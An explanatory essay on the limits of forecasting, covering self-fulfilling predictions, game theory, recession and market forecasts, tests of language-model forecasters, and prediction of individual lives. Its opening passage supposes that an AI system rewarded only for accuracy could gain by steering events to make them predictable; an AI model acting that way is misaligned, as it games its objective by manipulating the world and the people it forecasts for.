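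Retraining can lead straight to the worst forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes such a case, and a simple formula shows how it happens. Let the probability of an event be

$$R(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$$

The only stable forecast is 50%. Repeated retraining approaches it, because each error is 80% of the last, and the Brier score there is 0.25. But if the forecaster announces 100%, the event happens 90% of the time and the score is 0.10. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the effect of such a change into learning and steering. Learning means fitting the forecast to the world as it is. Announcing 100% while the event still has a 50% chance worsens the score from 0.25 to 0.50. Steering means changing the world to suit the forecast, which then improves the score from 0.50 to 0.10. An AI system rewarded only for accuracy could therefore gain by making events more predictable, whether or not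 anyone wanted those events.

Recommendation systems already give AI developers this kind of influence. If a model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays it prominently, so the visitor becomes more likely to watch it and the resulting data support the prediction. Stock forecasts can have a similar effect when traders act on them, depending on how many traders believe the forecast and how much they invest. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation that combined real credit records with assumed reactions by borrowers, so their results do not show how strongly real people respond to AI forecasts.

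A forecast can also be accurate and harmful. In Merton's bank run, either "the bank will fail" or "the bank will survive" may come true if enough depositors believe it. Better data about the bank's loans would not reveal which will happen, because that depends on which forecast depositors believe. Like Ismael's oracle, a superintelligence that depositors trusted could bring about either outcome by forecasting it.

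### Forecasters who forecast each other

Morgenstern later found a partial way out of the Holmes problem. In 1944 he and the mathematician John von Neumann published the book that founded game theory. In it, they gave Moriarty 100 points for catching Holmes, −50 if Holmes escapes through Dover, and 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover. If Holmes has a 40% chance of going to Dover, Moriarty can expect 40 points at either station. If Moriarty has a 60% chance of going to Dover, Holmes can't lower that figure. With these probabilities, Moriarty catches Holmes 48% of the time. Each man can correctly forecast the other's probabilities, but not which station he will choose.

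This solution requires each man to know what the other wants. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, asked what happens when they don't know this. In their example, two players each choose heads or tails every day. A wins if the choices match, and B wins if they differ. The prizes are things like an ice cream or a milkshake, and neither player knows how much the other values them.

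Suppose B has alternated between heads and tails for ten days, so A expects tails and plays tails. If B is good at predicting, she foresees this and plays heads, which makes A's forecast wrong. The players could avoid the problem by choosing at random, but a rational player does that only if both options seem exactly equally good. If B thinks A will play heads with 12.7% probability, the values she places on the four prizes would have to make heads and tails exactly equally good for her at that probability. On any given day her past observations allow only a finite number of forecasts, while her values could be any numbers in a range, so the probability of an exact tie is zero.

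This argument covers players who think only about the prize in the current round. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead, and to every possible way of learning from past moves. They proved that, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other in games where one side's gain is almost exactly the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both sides to randomise. According to the published abstract, forecasts differ substantially from the true probabilities "a positive fraction of the time", but the abstract doesn't give the size of that fraction.

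Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had earlier proved a theorem that seems to contradict this. In it, players learn to predict each other if each starts by giving some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. John Nachbar replied that this condition is hard to meet. Suppose each player thinks the other chooses moves by tossing a biased coin, and tries to learn the bias. Each then works out a best reply and plays it with certainty, so neither behaves like a coin. Two of Solomonoff's ideal learners would have the same problem, because each considers only computable opponents and neither is computable.

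Foster and Young put no limit on the players' computing power, so more intelligence alone would not exempt two rival AI systems from the theorem. If several powerful systems competed over prices, territory or computer security, each might keep misjudging the others even with a complete record of their actions. But the theorem assumes that players learn only from those actions. AI systems that could inspect each other's code or goals, or that trusted each other's promises, would have more information. Systems with shared interests may also settle into predictable habits, as drivers do in keeping to the same side of the road.

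The theorem assumes both sides are perfectly rational, so it also doesn't show that a much more capable AI would be unable to predict people. A person who plays heads too often, for example, is predictable. Foster and Young also note that an outside observer may be able to predict the players' long-run averages when the players cannot predict each other's next move.

### Predicting what people will know

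Popper had another reason for thinking that nobody can predict the future course of history. As McDonough (2021) explains in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, because "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not know how later generations would improve farming. Karl Marx's case is harder for a forecaster, because his own books added to what people knew. Capitalists could read in them about the weaknesses of capitalism and change their practices to prevent a revolution.

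The argument is strongest for the content of a discovery. Anyone who could write out next year's proof of a theorem today would already have the proof. But a mathematician can give an open problem a 70% chance of being solved within ten years without knowing the solution. The engineer Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. He was roughly right, though he could not have described all the techniques engineers would use. Such forecasts are uncertain because progress can stall or speed up, but making them involves no contradiction.

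Popper's reasoning also allows for good guesses about what will be discovered. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 and found it in 2012, and in between they could reasonably have given its discovery a high probability. Popper accepted that economists can predict what will happen under specified conditions. He was arguing against large historical prophecies, such as Marx's claim that capitalism must give way to socialism.

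The contradiction arises only when a predictor tries to foresee its own discoveries in full. A teacher who knows the answer can often predict what a class will find out, and a superintelligence far ahead of human science could foresee many human discoveries. But it could not list its own future discoveries without making them now. With unlimited computing power, it could already have worked out everything computable that followed from its data, so the discoveries it could not foresee would come mainly from new observations.

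## Why recessions and markets are hard to forecast

Economists publish monthly growth forecasts for many countries, so researchers can check how often they predict recessions. Prakash Loungani, an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), examined forecasts from 1989 to 1998 in *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts* and called the record of failure to predict recessions "virtually unblemished". *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) extended the check to 63 countries and the years 1992 to 2014. It counted 153 recessions, defined as calendar years in which a country's output fell. In April of the year before, the average private forecast showed a fall in output for only five of them. That number rose to 84 by April of the recession year and 118 by October.

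The economist Andrew Brigden found that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead (BNN Bloomberg, 2019). Almost none of the central banks' main economic models forecast the 2008 financial crisis (Hendry and Mizon, 2012).

False alarms were much rarer. The forecasts made the previous April wrongly predicted a recession in only eight of the 1,153 country-years without one. The best-known recent false alarm came in late 2022, when many economists expected a US recession the following year. The economy grew by more than 2% in 2023.

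The count of five out of 153 makes forecasters look worse than they were, because each published a single figure for growth rather than a probability of recession. Suppose the chance of a recession next year is 30%, and growth will be −3% if there is one and 4% if there isn't. The average is 1.9%, so a forecaster who judged the risk perfectly would still publish a positive number. In this example, the published figure turns negative only when the chance of recession passes 57%.

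But some of the error was avoidable. If forecasters used everything they knew, nobody could predict their next revision from their last one. An and colleagues found that one downward revision tended to follow another, so noticing the pattern could have improved the forecasts. Forecasters may have feared for their reputations, since wrongly predicting disaster can hurt a reputation more than correctly predicting it helps. But their forecasts were also too low in booms, by about 1.5 percentage points even in December of the boom year. An and colleagues take this as some evidence that forecasters lacked information more than incentives.

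### Poor data and few cases

Forecasters don't know exactly how the economy is doing now. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of output within weeks of the end of a quarter and then revise it repeatedly. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, cite an average revision of more than one percentage point in the annual growth rate, so an economy that seems to be growing by 1% may already be shrinking. Better measurement would help, while more computing could help only by combining the available figures more skilfully. But errors in measuring the current economy can't be the main problem in forecasting a year ahead, because the forecasts that An and colleagues studied were on average almost six points too high in the April before a recession, far more than a typical revision.

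Recessions are rare, so forecasters have few to learn from. In the United States, short-term government borrowing cost more than long-term borrowing before each of the eight recessions from 1969 to 2020. This warning sign appeared again in 2022, but no recession followed in 2023. The earlier record also included some luck, since the sign appeared in 2019 but a pandemic caused the 2020 recession.

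More computing can make it harder to tell useful recession indicators from lucky ones. Suppose economists agree on 16 occasions when the US economy looked at risk, and eight of them ended in recession. A yes-or-no indicator that is no better than a coin flip has one chance in 65,536 of sorting all 16 correctly. A computer can make a million indicators by combining about 1,400 data series in pairs, and about 15 of them would then have a perfect record by luck alone. Data from other countries add cases, but many recessions abroad share a cause, as in 2009, so they aren't independent tests. A better understanding of how recessions start would help more, because it would show which indicators are worth testing.

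### When old relationships stop working

Even a long and accurate record can mislead if people change their behaviour. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical models of the economy could not predict the effects of a new policy, because people's decisions depend on what they expect the government to do. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

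One of his examples concerns inflation. Firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each firm mistakes part of the general rise for stronger demand for its own product. Suppose that

$$\text{extra output} = 0.5 \times (\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

with everything in per cent. If inflation has varied around 2% for decades, firms expect 2%, and a statistician will find that extra output equals half of inflation, minus 1. The equation fits the data well, and it implies that steady inflation of 6% would keep output 2% above normal. If the government tries this, however, firms come to expect 6% and the extra output disappears. More data from the old period would only have measured the misleading equation more precisely. The slope of 0.5 can change too. In Lucas's model, firms respond less to a rise in their own prices if general inflation becomes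 more erratic.

Lucas thought forecasters could estimate a policy's effects well if it followed a stable and well-understood rule, because they could then work out what people would expect. In his example, a tax credit for investment usually lasts one year and then disappears for five, so firms hurry to invest while they can. By his rough calculation, the credit raises investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method suggested, because that method treated every credit as permanent. A mind that understood people's decisions better could therefore predict much more from the same data.

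Relationships also break without any change of policy. In *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) imagine a researcher who has discovered the exact process that generated all past data. If the average level then shifts, her forecasts are biased in one direction until she updates her estimate of it. Suppose a country's growth has averaged 2.5%, with random variation of about one point from year to year, and the average drops to 1%. Her model keeps forecasting 2.5%, and its average squared error rises from 1 to 1 + 1.5² = 3.25. Repeating last year's figure is less accurate than her model before the drop but more accurate from the second year after it, with an average squared error of 2 in both periods.

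Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, list nine sources of forecast error and consider shifts of this kind the most damaging. They use these shifts to explain why simple methods often win forecasting contests. In a Norwegian comparison they describe, crude extrapolation was more accurate than the central bank's model up to a year ahead, but the bank's model was more accurate at three years.

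Hendry (2005), in *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*, concludes that structural breaks are the key problem "rather than limited information". Breaks and limited information are harder to separate when a forecaster can look beyond the usual statistics, because detailed records of risky bank lending, for example, might have warned of a break in 2008. Without such evidence, even an ideal forecaster would need a few years of figures to distinguish a lasting drop of 1.5 points from bad luck.

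Other recessions begin outside the economy. A perfect economic model in early 2019 would have missed the recession of 2020 unless somebody supplied a forecast of the pandemic. Forecasts of output are then limited by how well viruses, wars and harvests can be predicted, and better economic data don't remove that limit. An and colleagues repeated their comparison without the recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, and forecasters did about as badly on the rest, so such crises don't explain the poor record. The test did not single out wars or natural disasters.

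### Why a known forecast moves today's price

Share prices are also hard to predict because traders act on forecasts immediately. Suppose everyone learns that a share selling for $100 today will sell for $110 tomorrow. Nobody will sell it for much less than $110, so the price jumps today and tomorrow's gain disappears. Economists call a market efficient if its prices already reflect all available information. Apart from a modest average return that rewards investors for taking risks, price changes in such a market depend mostly on news that nobody has yet, so unpredictable prices can be a sign that traders forecast well.

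Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) why no market can be perfectly efficient if information costs money. If prices revealed everything that research could discover, nobody would pay for research, since anyone could learn the results from the price for free. But if nobody did any research, prices wouldn't reflect that information, and the first trader to do some would profit.

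Grossman and Stiglitz resolved this by adding noise. In their model the supply of a share varies randomly, so a trader who sees a high price can't tell whether others have good news or the share is merely scarce. Some traders pay a cost c for research and the rest watch the price. When both groups do equally well overall,

$$\frac{\text{Var}(u \mid \text{price})}{\text{Var}(u \mid \text{research})} = e^{2ac}$$

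where u is the share's return, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and each variance is the uncertainty that remains for one group. If ac is 0.05, those who only watch the price face about 10.5% more variance than those who paid. If the cost halves, the difference falls to about 5%. Cheap AI research available to everyone should therefore make prices more informative and leave a smaller advantage for each user. The exact formula depends on convenient assumptions about risk and probability, and Grossman and Stiglitz could not prove their conclusions for markets in general.

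A forecast also becomes less profitable as traders act on it. Suppose some traders know that a $100 share will be worth $101 tomorrow, and every 10,000 shares they buy raise today's price by 10 cents. A single trader does best by buying 50,000 shares, which raises the price to $100.50 and earns $25,000. If nine traders have the same forecast and compete, each buys 10,000 shares. The price rises to $100.90, and together they earn only $9,000. The forecast is as accurate as before, but their buying has already raised the price most of the way to $101. A superintelligence could earn far more if it alone had the forecast than if it had many equally capable rivals, though its own purchases would still limit its profit.

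### Scattered knowledge and hidden patterns

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a reason to think missing data are the main obstacle. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that much economic knowledge is local and short-lived, such as a shipper's knowledge of which boats will sail half empty, and that no central planner could collect it all. Prices let people use this knowledge anyway. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less of it without knowing why it is scarce.

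On Hayek's view, a superintelligence would lack the data however well it reasoned. The argument is weaker now that phones, payment systems and sensors record so much of what people do, although some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody faces a choice. Hayek was also writing about planners, who must decide where each tonne of tin should go. Someone forecasting total output needs much less detail and can use market prices as a summary.

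Maymin (2010), in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, argues instead that computing power is the obstacle. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows only polynomially with their size, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two differ. Maymin considers trading rules that buy a share after certain patterns of rises and falls. With one share, finding the best rule is easy, because a computer can add up what followed each pattern. With many shares and a limited budget, the task becomes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items that fit in a bag. Nobody knows a method that solves this problem quickly in every case. Maymin concludes that if P and NP differ, some profitable patterns will stay hidden as price records grow.

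But a shortage of data would stop the search first. Twenty daily rises and falls can form about a million patterns, and a century of trading has only about 25,000 days. Most patterns have therefore never occurred in a given share's record, so no computer can learn from that record what usually follows them. Pooling 1,000 shares helps, but making the patterns ten days longer cancels the gain. Maymin also assumes that traders look for longer patterns as the record grows. His argument concerns the hardest cases, and approximate methods often solve knapsack problems well. He replies that even a few missed strategies could be very valuable.

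His evidence is thin. A strategy of buying recent winners and selling recent losers returned −6.56% in 1927–1940, 3.65% in 1941–1965 and 5.10% in 1965–1989, while the amount of price data grew fourteenfold. This fits his prediction that more opportunities go unnoticed as data grow, but too much else changed for three periods to show the cause. *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) builds on his result to argue that no market can be both efficient and competitive, so it has the same weaknesses.

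### Testing AI on the economy and on markets

Tests on past data can make AI forecasters look far better than they are, because a language model may have read about the outcomes during training. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a measure of how much a model has memorised about the period it is forecasting. For Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data end in December 2023, the measure is clearly positive for earlier years and about zero for 2024.

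Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't solve the problem. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models economic figures from a past date and told them to otherwise use only knowledge from before an earlier cutoff. They then repeated the request with the same figures but a date far in the future. A model that followed the instruction would give the same range of forecasts both times, but none of the tested models did. In one example, a model given figures from spring 2005 and a 2002 cutoff forecast that the US central bank's interest rate would rise from 3% to 5% by May 2006, which is what happened. One correct forecast could be luck, so the test compares many.

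Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the effect on share trading. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, no data and asked it how various shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. For periods after its training ended, the correlation was 0.25, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

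Errors in the timing of news can also create a false profit. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. It seemed to earn 0.32% a trade when the data matched each headline to that day's closing price, but many headlines had appeared after the market closed. When the rule could trade only after publication, it lost 0.067% a trade.

With these errors removed, Wang ran six models 91 times in simulated trading. No run had a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to broad types of share would explain. The models bought shares with the most positive news, but the news scores had almost no relation to returns over the next five days. *When Agents Trade* (2025), however, reports that AI agents can trade profitably in real time. Models can't rely on memorised outcomes in live trading, but the paper's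 examples include a gain of about 9% on one share and losses on bitcoin, and no model was consistently best. Wang found that two runs of the same model over the same period differed by 5.2 percentage points on average, so a short profitable run is weak evidence of skill.

The models in Wang's study were small or mid-sized, traded once a week, and chose among 56 of the largest American companies, whose shares professional investors study closely. The result is good evidence that ordinary models reading public headlines have no edge in trading those shares, but it doesn't show that a much stronger system with better data would have none.

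AI does better at estimating the present state of the economy. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models with web search predict 16 US statistics in the weeks before the figures were released, so no outcome could have been in the training data. They scored accuracy by how strongly each statistic usually moves share prices. GPT-5, released in 2025, tied with the consensus of professional economists, and the other three did somewhat worse. All four trailed the best human forecasts of consumer prices. New data visibly changed the predictions. For example, GPT-5's estimate of annual inflation for March 2026 jumped from about 2.7% to 3% on the day a report showed falling petrol stocks and the central bank published the minutes of its last meeting.

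Extra computing also helped in a later two-month test. A team of AI agents that checked one another's work scored slightly above the consensus, while the same model alone scored below it. The team stayed closer to the consensus and was right about the direction 54% of the time, compared with 38% for the single model.

A larger model does not necessarily make better longer-range forecasts. Carriero and colleagues trained a model with a million parameters on simulated data, then adapted it using economic figures as agencies first published them, so it had no access to later outcomes or revisions. It beat a simple statistical benchmark in about 80% of comparisons and matched or beat Chronos-2, a general forecasting model 120 times its size.

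Sudden shocks remain difficult to forecast. In *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*, Jetwiriyanon and Susnjak (2025) found that general forecasting models could match or outperform older methods. These models also became less accurate during rapid shocks, though they recovered faster. Carriero and colleagues cite another study in which Chronos-2 had its greatest advantage during crises, but the model's training data may have included those crises.

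A fair test of recession forecasts would have to run live for years. At the rate An and colleagues found, their 63 countries would have about seven recessions a year on average, but many would happen at the same time and together count as little more than one case.

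## How well individual lives and behaviour can be predicted

Researchers can test forecasts of individual lives on thousands of people at once, whereas they have few recessions on which to test economic forecasts. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test, the Fragile Families Challenge. The challenge used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers had visited or phoned the families when the child was born and at ages one, three, five and nine. They had also questioned teachers and tested the children at home.

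The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15. These were the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the family had faced eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken job training. The teams could learn from the true outcomes for half of the families. The organisers held back the rest and used some of them for the final scoring:

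$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where yᵢ is the true outcome for family i, ŷᵢ is the forecast and ȳ is the average in the training data. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and someone who gives every family the average scores 0.

The best score among the 160 teams was only about 0.2 for grades and for hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the typical error was only about 11% smaller than if the team had predicted the average for every child, and a score of 0.05 means it was 2.5% smaller. A simple model did almost as well as the winners and beat many of the other entries. Its four variables were the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine.

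The teams used very different methods, yet their forecasts were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and they all predicted the same families poorly. These were mostly unusual cases, such as children with very high or very low grades. This suggests that the data lacked the necessary information, though there may also have been patterns that no method could learn from about 2,000 training families.

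Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) checked whether the six outcomes were unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, they used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. A few outcomes were much more predictable, including the child's height (R² of 0.62) and the household's income (0.53). These outcomes change slowly or follow a regular course. A model that used only the child's sex and relative height at age nine predicted height at 15 as well as the best complex model.

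### Why the forecasts failed

*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) applies the familiar division into irreducible and avoidable error to forecasts of life outcomes. The irreducible error is how much outcomes vary among people with identical records. The paper calls the avoidable part "learning error".

The team interviewed 40 of the families to find out where the errors came from. They chose many children whose grades were far above or below the best forecast. The main interviewer for each family knew neither the forecast nor the grades.

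Some children's lives changed after the last survey used for the forecasts, at age nine, so the forecasts could not take these events into account. A girl the paper calls Bella had a happy childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but reported 1.75. That term he was attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from working downstairs.

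Other information existed, but the surveys missed it or recorded it too crudely. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because a neighbour got her ready for school each morning and her grandparents took her in. The surveys had not recorded this support. Hennessey had told the surveyors that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes called the police.

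The interviews make these causes plausible but can't establish how much of the error each one explains. Anyone who looks back over six years of a child's life can probably find something that seems to explain a surprising grade.

Lundberg and colleagues also explain why collecting more data is not a simple remedy. Adding families reduces only the learning error, while adding questions reduces the irreducible error but makes learning harder, because fewer families have similar answers. Even with 1,000 variables, a model that includes each variable and each pair of variables has 500,500 numbers to estimate. A superintelligence might need fewer cases if it already understood how lives develop, but Lundberg and colleagues saw no evidence that human experts have such knowledge.

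### Deaths and births in national registers

National registers offer far more cases. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) used daily records of the jobs, incomes, addresses and hospital diagnoses of people in Denmark. They turned each person's life from 2008 to 2015 into a series of artificial sentences, one for each event, and trained a neural network called life2vec on them, much as developers train language models on text.

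The main test of life2vec was to predict which people between their thirties and mid-fifties would die within four years. It scored 0.41 on a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, where guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. This was 11% better than the other methods tested. The deaths to which life2vec had given the lowest probability included two accidents, a brain tumour and a heart attack.

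Savcisens and colleagues present this as evidence that detailed data make individual lives predictable, in contrast to the Fragile Families result, but the difference is partly due to the scoring. The Matthews coefficient is an ordinary correlation between yes-or-no forecasts and yes-or-no outcomes, so its square is roughly comparable to R². The square of 0.41 is 0.17, slightly below the best Fragile Families score for grades.

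A Dutch competition called PreFer compared registers with a survey. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*. The 147 participants used data up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. The scoring used F1, which combines precision P, the share of predicted parents who had a child, with recall R, the share of actual parents whom the model identified:

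$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The best model using registers of about 6 million people had an F1 score of 0.59. It identified 64% of the people who had a child, but only 55% of those it predicted would have a child did. The best model using the survey, which had known outcomes for only 1,382 people, had an F1 score of 0.76. It identified 66% of the people who had a child, and 91% of those it predicted would have a child did. The survey had a higher proportion of new parents, which raises F1, but the survey model also had the smaller squared error when Sivak and colleagues compared both models on the same people.

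The survey had asked people whether and when they intended to have a child, and that answer alone gave a score of 0.64. The register model improved very little after the first 100,000 training cases. A version of life2vec and a large language model each scored 0.57, slightly worse than an older method based on decision trees. Asking people about their intentions therefore helped more than adding millions of cases or using a more elaborate model.

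Sivak and colleagues also estimated the best score anyone could achieve on the survey. They simulated people whose age, relationship and intentions the forecaster knew, but set at random when a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy lasted and whether contraception failed. The best possible score was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. Better medical data might raise this limit, since some of the events treated as random may have measurable causes. But the simulation left out chance events in people's jobs, health and relationships, and including them would lower the limit.

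### Where people will be in an hour

*Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010) reported that people's movements are potentially 93% predictable, which seems to contradict these results. The study used three months of phone records for 45,000 people. The records showed which phone tower each person was near, and a tower covered about 3 square kilometres on average.

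Someone who moved at random between the places a typical person visited would have been equally likely to be at any of about 64 towers, an uncertainty of 6 bits. Taking account of the order and timing of real visits reduced this to about 0.8 bits. Suppose a forecaster is right with probability Π. The remaining uncertainty is whether the forecast is right and, if it is wrong, which of the other N − 1 places the person is in. It can therefore be no larger than

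$$S = -\Pi\log_2 \Pi - (1-\Pi)\log_2(1-\Pi) + (1-\Pi)\log_2(N-1)$$

With S = 0.8 and N = 64, the solution is Π ≈ 0.93, so no method that uses only past locations can be right more than about 93% of the time. Song and colleagues calculated this limit but did not make forecasts that reached it. Guessing each person's most common location for that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time.

Most of this predictability comes from people staying where they are. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, analysed location data from 604 people in Copenhagen. At a similar scale, predicting that a person would not move was right 88% of the time. When they considered only where people went next, the ceiling on accuracy fell to 71%, and a simple model was right 40% of the time. Simple models can sometimes get close to such ceilings.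 Xin Lu and colleagues calculated a ceiling of 88% for one set of phone users and reached 87% accuracy for those with stable habits.

These ceilings apply only to forecasts based on past locations alone. A forecaster who had also seen the person's diary or plane ticket could exceed them.

Where possible, the table converts the scores to a common scale by squaring the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. For PreFer, this correlation follows from the published precision and recall. The converted scores slightly overstate accuracy, because a correlation does not fall when forecasts are consistently too high or too low.

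| Forecast | Published score | Approximate R² |
|---|---|---|
| School grades six years ahead | R² of 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Eviction, job loss and similar outcomes six years ahead | R² of about 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Death within four years | Matthews coefficient of 0.41 | 0.17 |
| A child within three years, from registers | F1 of 0.59 | 0.27 |
| A child within three years, from a survey | F1 of 0.76 | 0.53 |
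| Nearest phone tower in the next hour | Ceiling of 93% | None, because it is a limit and not a result |

### AI models of particular people

Language models can now imitate individuals. In one study, researchers gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people and had it answer survey questions as each person would. According to *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the model was 85% as accurate as people are at reproducing their own answers when asked again.

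A model can predict most people's answers correctly while learning little about any of them. If 80% of people agree with a statement, a model that always predicts "agree" is right for 80% of them, but it can't distinguish one person from another.

Peng and colleagues therefore ran a harder test. They built "digital twins" of people from their answers to over 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The twins' accuracy averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 0.746 for a model given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and political party. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged 0.20, which is an R² of about 0.04. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that models' personality predictions often stayed close to the population average, though GPT-4 was a partial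 exception.

Group averages are usually easier to predict than individual outcomes. If 10,000 people each have an independent 22% chance of having a child, the total will be within about 80 of 2,200 roughly 95% of the time, even if nobody can predict which people will have one. But averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person. The twins shared many errors, so their average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average, which is about as close as a researcher could get by asking ten real people.

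AI has done better at predicting choices in laboratory experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model called Centaur on 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 experiments, then tested it on participants left out of the training data. Its average log loss was equivalent to giving each person's actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models. But Centaur was given the person's earlier choices in the same experiment and had to predict only the next one, which is much easier than predicting a life six years ahead.

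### Whether anyone could measure a brain well enough

A superintelligence might try to measure the brain directly instead of relying on surveys and records. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in living sense organs can behave either chaotically or regularly. AI Impacts gives a Lyapunov time of less than a second for neurons, so even a measurement accurate to a millionth of the tolerable error would predict a chaotic neuron's activity for less than 14 seconds.

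Chaos could also make a brain harder to simulate. A simple model of a neuron works only if smaller details don't matter. If the neuron amplifies disturbances in its proteins, the simulation must include the proteins, and if the proteins amplify disturbances in their atoms, it must include the atoms too. Heninger and Johnson leave open whether the amplification reaches behaviour or dies out at a lower level.

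The computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered a more fundamental obstacle in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*. Quantum theory implies that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose a machine could copy the states |0⟩ and |1⟩. Because quantum theory is linear, the machine would act on an equal mixture of the two as follows:

$$\frac{|0\rangle + |1\rangle}{\sqrt{2}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{|0\rangle|0\rangle + |1\rangle|1\rangle}{\sqrt{2}}$$

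A true copy would also contain the combinations |0⟩|1⟩ and |1⟩|0⟩, so the machine has not copied the state. If a person's decisions depended on such states, no scanner could copy everything that influenced them.

Aaronson suggested that chaos might amplify these states, for instance through the channels that let sodium ions into neurons. Physicists can calculate the probabilities for ordinary quantum randomness, but he speculated that some of these states might trace back to the early universe and that nobody could assign them reliable probabilities. He did not claim that the brain works this way.

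Most behaviour may not depend on such fine detail. Nobody can copy the quantum states in a computer chip, yet people can copy its software because the chip responds only to whether a voltage is high or low. If decisions similarly depend on the combined activity of many neurons, an imperfect scan could be enough to predict them. Aaronson recognised that whether they do is an open question about biology. The phone records are some evidence that fine detail often doesn't matter, since a person's location is usually predictable without any information about their brain. Unmeasurable detail is more likely to matter when someone is almost evenly torn between two options.

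Whether computing power or measurement is the limit matters less than it seems for predicting whole lives. Even a perfect copy of Bella's brain at nine would not have revealed that her father was going to die.

### What richer data could add

Richer data could probably reduce the errors that came from missing or crude information, as in the cases of Lola and Hennessey. PreFer provides some direct evidence of this, since the survey model's score rose from 0.63 to 0.68 when Sivak and colleagues added the register model's forecasts, on the people for whom both were available. Sensitive medical records, which the competition excluded, might help further. Events such as the death of Bella's father are different, because a forecaster that updates after they happen is predicting less far ahead.

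Better AI might reduce the learning error. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) adapted a 24-billion-parameter language model to life histories from long-running surveys. The model's general knowledge is meant to compensate for the small number of cases.

An experiment could measure these sources of error separately. Researchers could recruit 100,000 volunteers and link their official records to yearly interviews, medical data and phone locations. Several teams, some using the most capable AI available, would publish forecasts one year and six years ahead. They would then repeat the forecasts with fewer people, and again leaving out one type of data at a time. If accuracy kept rising with the number of people, learning error would be a large part of the total error. If it rose mainly when the teams added interviews or medical data, missing information would be the larger part.

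After six years, the organisers would give the models a list of what had happened to each person since the first forecasts, such as bereavements, divorces and moves, sorted into categories chosen at the start. The models would then estimate the outcomes again. The new estimates would not be forecasts, but the improvement in accuracy would indicate how much of the original error came from later events.

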